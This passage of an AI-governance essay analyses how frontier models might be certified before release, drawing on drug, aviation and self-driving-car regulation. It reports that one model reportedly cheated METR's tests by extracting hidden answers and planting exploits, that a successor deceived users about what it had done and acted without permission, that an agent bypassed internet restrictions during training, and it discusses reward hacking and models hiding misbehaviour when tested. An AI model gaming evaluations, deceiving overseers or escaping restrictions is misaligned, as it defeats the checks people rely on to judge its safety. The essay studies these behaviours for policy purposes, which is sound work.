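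A new model's behaviour is easier to forecast once the model exists. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI researchers applied to the company's GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

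Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, on the categories where both could be used. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many of those rates barely changed.

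The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by a shortcut its developers did not intend. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging, but a certifier would have had to base a decision on the original forecast.

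METR judged that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models replicating outside human control. It later extended this judgement to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it found no risk-critical changes to what the model could access, its architecture or its training incentives. A statute could likewise let an earlier finding apply to later models until one of a list of conditions changes. This would resemble the EU's case-by-case rule for genetically modified organisms.

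Someone should still test the new model, because a successor can behave worse. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was more often deceptive about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. A certifier who relied only on the older model's results would have missed these problems.

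### Where tests run out

A test can also stop being informative because the model has become too capable for it or found a way around it. Both happened in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model a set of software tasks and estimates its "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

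GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
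|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for judging a strong model. Counting them as failures probably understates what the model can do, since breaking into the scoring system takes some skill and an attacker would not care about the rules. If a law barred release above a horizon of 48 hours, the model would pass on the first estimate and fail on the other two.

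METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement seems sensible, but it depends partly on the developer's own figures and partly on progress having stayed on trend, and a gate exists largely to guard against a break in that trend.

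Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which is one reason a test that finds no problems can be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. If a future model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

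### Safety cases for training runs

Since no single test is enough, a law could require the developer to explain how all its evidence fits together. Safety-critical industries do this with safety cases. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for AI. It thinks a safety case should ideally conclude by bounding the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system, and says a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

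A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not damage computers outside the developer's network. This could rest on claims that the model cannot leave its sandbox (the sealed environment in which it runs), that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. The evidence might include attempted break-outs, timed drills and the monitors' record on known cases. A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim, or for two safeguards that would fail together.

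*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In Belfield's plan for pre-approving training runs, a developer might first have to submit this explanation, called a safety case, as nuclear operators do.

On 28 September 2026, after one of its agents had bypassed internet restrictions during training, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

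*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, describes the procedure in OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documentation covers training the model to behave as intended, containing it in a sandbox, and monitoring it as it runs. A member of another team looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a written dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

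According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. An aircraft keeps the design that its engineers analysed, but reinforcement learning changes a model throughout the run, so a safety case written at the start will soon be out of date. A statute that copied OpenAI's procedure should therefore treat acceptance as conditional and require a new safety case at checkpoints.

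OpenAI acknowledges the main technical objection when it says that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The breakthrough scaling that Lourie and colleagues found gives that concern some support.

thezvi has a different objection. He calls the guidelines a good list of aspirations, and far better than current practice, but worries about arguing from a list of known dangers and safeguards. He doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it, whereas he does not see this in OpenAI's guidelines.

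The first of these criticisms seems right, and it applies to more than OpenAI. Careful data review and a well-defended sandbox probably reduce the risk, but a list of good practices doesn't show how much risk remains or whether it is low enough. The safety case also comes from a developer that wants to proceed. An internal dissent helps, though its author works for the same company. A safety case is still worth requiring because it exposes the assumptions to whoever reviews the evidence, but the developer should also have to produce the measurements that support it.

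### What a statute can require

The developer should pre-register its tests, scoring rules and pass marks by filing them before it sees any results. Otherwise it can keep testing until it gets a good result. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each of which fails 3 times in 10,000 on average. Each version has a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The filing should also cover awkward cases, including how to score cheating, and the developer should report every version it tested.

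Williams and colleagues offer a useful precedent by registering three hypotheses and their scoring method, freezing the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, and reporting that one hypothesis had found no support. The precedent is imperfect because the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after GPT-5.4's release. A statute should also let unplanned findings count against the developer, because the most important failure may be one that nobody thought to register.

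Every forecast should come with a margin of error, the range of scale over which someone has checked the method, and a record of how earlier forecasts turned out. The margin should reflect the method's worst errors as well as its typical ones. Suppose a law allowed at most 10 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. A certifier that allowed for a fivefold error would accept any forecast up to 2. It would have passed the forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking, although the real rate was 35.2. A certifier that allowed for a 21-fold error would accept only forecasts up to about 0.5, so it would have rejected that one. A margin that large would also block some harmless models, which would give developers a reason to improve their forecasts.

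A summary score would have concealed the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, so reviewers need the transcripts, the discarded trials and the model's recorded reasoning. They also need enough computing power to repeat the tests and the freedom to report what they find. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

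Agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026 go somewhat further. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. A law could make such terms compulsory and require that the certifier receive the unredacted reports.

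A trial should use the same tools, permissions, safeguards and length of task as the step it is meant to justify, and have similar users. The ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues studied excluded business accounts, file attachments and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so they would be weak evidence for releasing a coding agent to companies. For a training run, the nearest equivalent is a smaller run with the same kinds of task and the same containment. OpenAI did something similar while its largest planned run was on hold in August 2026. It used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

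The law can also base the number of required trials on the size of the next release. If that release would involve 100 million uses and the legislature would tolerate at most 300 failures of a certain kind, the developer would need a million trials without such a failure, by the rule of three. For a harm so grave that one occurrence would be too many, even 300 million would not be enough. The developer would instead have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that its safeguards hold against skilled people trying to defeat them. If it can show neither, the certifier could still allow a smaller release, with fewer users or less powerful tools, provided the remaining harm would be bearable.

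## Who certifies, by what standard, and what silence means

Under these laws, someone has to decide whether the evaluation evidence is good enough for the developer to proceed. Who decides, what standard they apply, and what happens if they don't respond all affect one another. For example, if an understaffed certifier falls behind, a law that treats silence as refusal delays the developer, while one that treats silence as consent allows the release of a model that nobody has examined.

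### Four possible certifiers

| Certifier | Expertise | Independence | Capacity | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Highest, since its staff built the model | None | Ample | Complete, except for government intelligence |
| A private assessor that the developer pays | Good, but few firms have it | Weak, unless someone else chooses and pays the assessor | Small at present; can grow with demand | Whatever the contract or the law secures |
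| A government evaluator | Hard to recruit | Free of the developer's money; exposed to politics and to staff who move to and from industry | Depends on its budget | Can combine the developer's secrets with classified intelligence |
| A court | Borrowed from expert witnesses | Strongest | A few cases, decided slowly | Can order disclosure and hear evidence in private |

The developer knows its model best and gains most from approving it. Having someone else decide helps only if that person does more than read the developer's account. *Certified Safe* describes two companies that deceived a government certifier. Volkswagen hid software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and American regulators found out in August 2015 only when an employee defied instructions and told them. Boeing persuaded the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2014 to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX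 airliner, and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during certification.

Governments usually turn to private assessors when officials can't examine everything themselves, as the US government does to check the security of the many cloud services it buys. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, doubts that this reasoning applies to frontier AI, because the country has only about five frontier developers and hardly any firms qualified to audit them. With so few, she suggests, government assessment might be quicker to set up and harder for industry to capture. She accepts that a mix of government and private assessment would make sense if the number of model versions and internal deployments grew.

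A government evaluator would have its own difficulties. The obvious candidate in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Khan estimates that a House draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, and expects expert staff and classified computing facilities to run short before ordinary computing power does. Most of the people best able to judge a frontier model have worked for a frontier developer and may want to again, so she calls for recusal rules and cooling-off periods. Officials would also need security clearances and interagency agreements to use classified intelligence in an evaluation, and Khan finds that no workable arrangements exist.

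The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. *Certified Safe* argues that an AI regulator could manage with far fewer because it would have few projects at a time and could hire academics as consultants.

Judges cannot run tests, and they act only when someone brings a case, so they are better suited to reviewing a certifier's decision than to making it. But a court can still shape the system. In 1996 the High Court in Gujarat, a state in western India, created a scheme of private pollution audits because official inspections seemed to be failing. Researchers later used that scheme for the best available experiment on paid assessors.

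### The Gujarat audit experiment

Under the court's scheme, factories with high pollution potential hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to measure their emissions in three seasons. Under the rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But the average plant paid only about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost around $800, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

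Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants, about half of them chosen at random for the new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy, ranging from $700 for auditors whose readings were furthest from the repeat readings to $1,050 for the closest half.

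| Measure, near the end of the second year | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, across all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The ordinary audits missed most violations. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while repeat visits found 59% above it. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from honest firms taking the new work.

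The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The threat was credible because the authorities had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial. Truthful reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

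The trial tested the reforms only as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depend on one another. An auditor could collect a higher fee without doing the work if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would do little to deter cheating if a reputation for leniency still won customers. Khan names rotation and independent selection as the standard remedies for an auditor's conflict of interest, but Gujarat had already tried a form of rotation, the old three-year limit, without much success.

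The central fund would be easy to copy for AI, with a levy on a handful of large developers. Random assignment means less when only three or four assessors are competent. Repeat tests might be simpler than in Gujarat, because a second team can run the same saved model, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day. But there is no agreed way to measure a model's dangerous abilities, as there is for particles in smoke. These reforms would make assessors more honest, but honest assessors using the same weak test would still miss the same danger.

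### Standards and the burden of proof

An honest certifier still needs to know what to decide. Legislators have four main standards to choose from.

| Standard | Where it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No unreasonable risk | US vehicle safety law | Leaves most of the decision to the certifier's judgement |
| Benefits outweigh risks | Drug approval; the FRONTIER Act's test for private assessors | Can accept a grave danger in return for large gains |
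| No imminent catastrophe | The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | Lets through dangers that are serious but not yet close |
| Compliance with a listed test | Aircraft certification | Covers only the dangers that somebody listed |

A ban on "unreasonable" risk can adapt to new dangers, but a developer cannot easily predict how the certifier will apply it. *Certified Safe* discusses a more structured version for risks that nobody can reliably quantify. The developer must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and the certifier refuses anything above a clearly unacceptable level.

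A standard that weighs benefits against risks can permit large risks. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. The people harmed by the disaster may not be the ones who benefit, and most of them would have had no say. A legislature that adopts this standard should also cap the risk, whatever the benefits.

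Imminent catastrophe is a suitable standard for stop orders. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute, in one of several listed ways, to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This standard would be far too weak for a gate, because a model may show no sign of imminent catastrophe when nobody has looked for one.

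Aircraft rules are at the other extreme. Once a twin-engined airliner reaches 400 feet after take-off, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. The agency's rules for commercial space launches limit expected casualties to 0.0001 per launch or re-entry. Such tests are predictable and hard to dispute. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell call their weakness the "Lucretius problem". As *Certified Safe* explains it, regulators set standards on the false belief that future harms will not be much worse than past ones, or much different.

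For frontier models, it seems best for the law to combine a general standard of acceptable risk with a minimum set of tests. Failing any test would bar the larger training run or wider deployment, but passing all of them would not guarantee approval.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for AI. For example, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fell on both sides of a 48-hour limit. Under a law with such a limit, the model would stay barred if the developer had to show that it was below the limit, but the developer could release it on the same evidence if the government had to show that it was above.

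*Governing AI R&amp;D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes approval regulation as a system in which companies must demonstrate safety before regulators let them market a product. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense when a law requires approval in advance, because the developer holds the model and can run more tests when the results are unclear. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary must justify an emergency order if a developer challenges it. Putting the burden on the government is easier to defend when an order interrupts a lawful activity, but the government will then need good access to the developer's evidence.

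### The cost of each mistake

No test separates safe models from unsafe ones perfectly. Suppose that 5% of the models that reach a gate are unsafe. The certifier's test catches 80% of the unsafe models, but it also wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Safe | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

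About 1.2% of the models that pass are unsafe (10 of 865), compared with about 30% of those that fail (40 of 135). The test makes releasing an unsafe model considerably less likely. But about 70% of the models held back are safe, because safe models are much more common to begin with.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let H be the harm from letting through one unsafe model, and D the loss from holding back one safe model. Barring the 135 models that fail prevents 40H of harm but loses 95D, so it is worthwhile if H is more than about 2.4 times D. Letting through the 865 that pass gains 855D but causes 10H of harm, so it is worthwhile only if H is less than 85.5 times D. Between those ratios, the certifier should follow the test result. Above 85.5, a pass is not enough, and the certifier should ask for more evidence.

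The same reasoning applies to the pass mark. Suppose a stricter mark catches 95% of unsafe models but fails 40% of safe ones. On average, 2.5 unsafe models would get through instead of 10, while the number of safe models held back would rise from 95 to 380. The change avoids losses of 7.5H but adds losses of 285D, so the stricter mark is better if H is more than 38 times D. The lenient mark may be enough for a model whose worst likely fault is bad advice. But if a model might help somebody release a pathogen, H could well exceed 228 times D, and then even a pass on the stricter test would not justify release.

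These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. There have been too few frontier models to estimate what share is unsafe. If 20% were unsafe, 5.3% of those that passed the original test would be unsafe. The catch rate is also uncertain, because a model may recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. If the test caught only 40% of unsafe models, and 5% of all models were unsafe, 3.4% of those that passed would be unsafe. *Certified Safe* asks for tests with low rates of both kinds of error but sets no figures, on the ground that the right ones depend on the context. A statute could at least require the certifier to publish its estimates of both error rates and how much worse it assumed one kind of error to be than the other.

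### When nobody decides

American drug law has two default rules, one for trials and one for sales. A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases before it seeks approval. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for benefits and common side effects in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo, usually in several hundred to several thousand patients.

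Before the first trial, the company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the study. It then waits 30 days. If the agency is silent, the trial may begin, provided an ethics board has approved it. The FDA can impose a clinical hold if it finds that the trial would expose people to unreasonable risk, or that it has too little information to judge. The hold bars the trial until the company resolves the problem.

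The FDA's review period of up to 30 days applies to the original application, not to each phase, as *Certified Safe* describes it. Later trials normally proceed as amendments to that application. The company can start a Phase 2 trial once it has sent the FDA the new plan and an ethics board has approved it, although the agency may impose a hold at any time. The phases are therefore less strict than their reputation suggests. Companies avoid rushing through them mainly because a failed trial is expensive and they know the FDA will examine all the results at the end.

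The default reverses when the company wants to sell the drug. FDA experts have 6 to 10 months to review the application, but if they are late, the drug stays off the market. Congress adopted this rule only after years of using the opposite one. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people. The law Congress passed the next year required evidence of safety before sale, but if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the application took effect.

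Under that default, a drug was delayed only if officials acted. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, mostly abroad. In 1962, Congress required the FDA to explicitly approve a drug before it could go on sale, and required proof that the drug worked.

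The two rules make sense together because silence can reasonably mean consent when a step is small, closely watched and easy to reverse. A first drug trial involves a few dozen people who have agreed to take part. Doctors watch them closely, and the company can stop the trial within a day. A drug on sale may reach millions of people before anyone notices a problem. The EU requires written consent even for a small field trial of a modified organism, which fits the same principle because an organism that escapes may be impossible to recall.

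OpenAI proposed the opposite arrangement for AI in a June 2026 blueprint for federal law. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan objects that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission to release.

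| Default rule | Example | Effect of a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The step stays barred | Sale of a new drug | The developer waits, perhaps for a long time |
| The step becomes lawful | A first drug trial; release under OpenAI's blueprint | The step goes ahead unexamined |
| The deadline moves once | Khan's suggestion | The evaluator gains time, and the law still needs a final default |
| A restriction lapses | The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | The activity resumes, even if the danger remains |

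The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would expire after 45 days and its final orders after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. These time limits would protect developers from restrictions that officials have forgotten about, but a restriction could also lapse because an overworked department failed to act.

A law for frontier models could separate trials from general release, as the FDA does for drugs. A trial with 500 named users, whose access the developer can withdraw, might begin 30 days after filing unless the certifier objects. General release and publication of the weights would need written approval. If the certifier delays, the developer could ask a court to order a decision by a certain date, but the certifier would still be free to refuse. The law should also say who decides when an application is complete. Otherwise an official could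 stall the review by repeatedly asking for more information, or a developer could start the review period with an incomplete application.

### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Advocates of approval regulation for AI often point to the FDA, and Carpenter and Ezell have examined how well the comparison holds. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* quotes many of their objections and tries to answer them.

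Their most serious objection is that a certifier of frontier models would lack the evidence drug regulators have. Drug approval, they write, belongs to "the world of large samples and well-defined risks". In a trial, thousands of patients take the same compound and researchers record the outcomes, which the FDA can compare with decades of experience. A certifier of frontier models would see only a few systems, each different from the last, and would worry most about events that have never occurred. Salvador replies that certification may not need precise probabilities, and that large-scale testing in a sealed environment could build up some of the missing experience. Such testing helps with failures that testers know how to provoke, but much less with dangers nobody has imagined.

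Carpenter and Ezell also worry that the number of firms could become "so large as to defy manageability". Salvador considers this easier to answer, because he expected a single frontier training run to cost $1 billion by 2027, which few firms could afford. Khan's count of about five frontier developers in 2026 is consistent with this so far. But Salvador also cites a forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as those at the 10^26 threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to only $1 million by 2028. The number of firms able to build such a model could then grow quickly, even if few could afford to build the most advanced ones.

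Applicants may also cheat, although Carpenter and Ezell identify a partial deterrent. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they have good reason not to deceive an agency whose approval they will soon need again. Salvador thinks this applies to AI, where rivals overtake a leading model within about a year. He suggests that Boeing may have been readier to deceive the FAA because it sought approval for new designs less often. The argument is reasonable in ordinary times, but a developer that believed its next model would put it permanently ahead would care much less about future approvals. Salvador concedes that secret internal use would be most tempting when the expected benefits were immense.

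Reviews can also take too long. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but that is still about as long as any lead in frontier AI lasts. Mark and Scher fear that American agencies' rulemaking procedures are too slow for the technology. Salvador would save time by having officials plan the tests while the developer is still training the model.

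Salvador grades 12 practical challenges for approval regulation and calls five of them "deep", meaning that without much more research they could prevent it from working. Two of the five are deciding what must be shown about a model before its release and finding reliable ways to show it.

AI regulation could adopt the FDA's staged trials, its burden on the applicant and its requirement of explicit approval before wide sale, but mostly not the statistics behind drug approvals. Aircraft certification, on which Salvador models his scheme, is a closer fit because it has listed tests and special conditions. Anthropic proposed a similar system in June 2026, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed, but that system would also need reliable tests.

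Opponents of approval can fairly say that a regulator without such tests will make bad decisions. OpenAI's blueprint would leave the decision with developers and rely on disclosure and on liability for severe harm. But as Khan points out, liability does not undo a catastrophe, and a developer that decides for itself has to use much the same imperfect tests and stands to profit from the answer.

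## Self-driving vehicles: permits earned by earlier testing

California's rules for self-driving vehicles have the longest working record of any law that makes AI developers test earlier systems before scaling up. The rules for testing with a person behind the wheel took effect in September 2014. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) gives 2 April 2018 as the start date for driverless testing and public use. By then, 50 manufacturers held permits to test with a driver.

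The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since rewritten both sets of rules. It published its last changes for comment in January and February 2026, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), and announced the final version on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The 2018 rules set no minimum mileage, but the new ones require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, as the DMV had proposed in 2025.

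### From a test driver to paying passengers

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7, Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its vehicles first on private ground, in conditions that simulate, as closely as practicable, the public roads where it wants to use them. The company also needs a safety case and $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover. The DMV can then give it a permit to test on public roads with a trained driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over immediately.

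The company needs another permit to remove that driver. It must already have driven the required miles in autonomous mode throughout the "operational design domain", the conditions the system is designed for, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. It must also notify the local authorities, though it does not need their consent, and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with an empty vehicle. The company may carry members of the public during testing but may not charge them.

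California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8, Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 100,000 test miles for a driverless car and a million for a driverless truck before deployment, which means operation outside a testing programme. Half of those miles must be driven with someone in the driver's seat and half with nobody in it.

| Permission sought | Ordinary vehicle | Heavy vehicle (10,001 pounds or more) |
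|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests under controlled conditions; no minimum mileage | The same |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver | 500,000 miles with a driver |
| Driverless deployment | A further 50,000 miles without a driver | A further 500,000 miles without a driver |
| A significant change to a deployment permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles for each permission. Trucks need 500,000 miles for each phase, but a company may drive up to 400,000 of them outside California if it files the same reports on them. The DMV can use the remaining 100,000 miles to check whether results from other states hold in California. The out-of-state allowance matters because many companies have been testing their trucks in states such as Texas. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*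 contrasts California's phased permits with less prescriptive rules in at least 26 other states.

No autonomous truck has got far through this permit process yet. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The Teamsters union had sued to overturn the truck rules a few days earlier.

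A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport. The Commission created its permits in 2018 and 2020. Pilot permits allow free rides, and deployment permits allow fares. The company must first get the corresponding DMV permit for the vehicle, and for deployment it must also file a passenger safety plan. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new DMV rules leave these requirements unchanged.

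### What the DMV has to decide

The DMV must approve a deployment if the company supplies everything required and satisfies the department, through its testing, that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. This standard is broad. The rules set no maximum number of crashes or failures in the test miles, so two companies could complete the same mileage with very different results and both remain eligible.

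A company applying to test driverless vehicles must describe every failure in the past year that stopped the system from driving reliably, and include its crash reports to federal regulators. It must also list each instance of hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. Hard braking means slowing by more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and losing at least 3 metres per second of speed. During testing, a company must report each failure that made the driver take over, even if a simulation suggests that no harm would have resulted.

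The safety case must cover the vehicle's software, cybersecurity and remote staff, and the company's response to incidents. The DMV may consult outside experts on it, but the company submits a "comprehensive description", not necessarily all the underlying evidence. For deployment, the company must sign its reports under penalty of perjury.

If the DMV does not decide on an application, the company cannot move its vehicles to the next permit stage. The department has 10 business days to say whether an application to test is complete, but no deadline for judging its contents. For deployment, it has 30 business days to identify missing documents and another 30, once the application is complete, to identify deficiencies. An application with unresolved problems expires a year after the company first submitted it. The DMV must also give public notice of a driverless application and wait 30 days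 before approving it.

A company must apply again to operate in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours or with a different vehicle model. It must also do so to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, lift a restriction or change the level of automation. The list omits the number of vehicles, which is the most important gap, and updates to the driving software. A company with 100 deployed cars could therefore add thousands more, or replace much of the software, without a new permit if none of the listed features changed.

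The California rules control where and how a system operates much better than they control fleet size. A safety case may include the expected fleet size but does not have to, and a company need not pause at 1,000 cars for a review of its first 100. The DMV can, however, reduce a fleet that proves dangerous. A deployment permit has no expiry date, whereas a testing permit lasts two years.

### What 50,000 miles can prove

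Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the American traffic death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

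| Event | Rate with human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles without one to match that rate | Multiple of 50,000 | Multiple of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 5,500 | 550 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 78 | 7.8 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 32 | 3.2 |

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Those cars would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 20 hours to cover California's 50,000 miles.

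Real fleets will have some crashes, and a regulator may want to know that they are safer than human drivers. Showing this takes much more driving. If autonomous vehicles caused 20% fewer deaths per mile, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Driving that far would take the same 100 cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish how safe the vehicles were before they went into use, and that regulators would need other kinds of evidence and adaptable rules.

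Driving 50,000 miles cannot show that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver, because a car with a death rate thousands of times higher could cover that distance without a death. Testing over that distance can still reveal more common problems. Suppose a car brakes hard for no good reason 10 times in 50,000 miles. The true rate is then probably between once every 2,700 miles and once every 10,400, which is precise enough to identify a poor system. But nobody has established how well a low rate of hard braking predicts a low rate of deaths.

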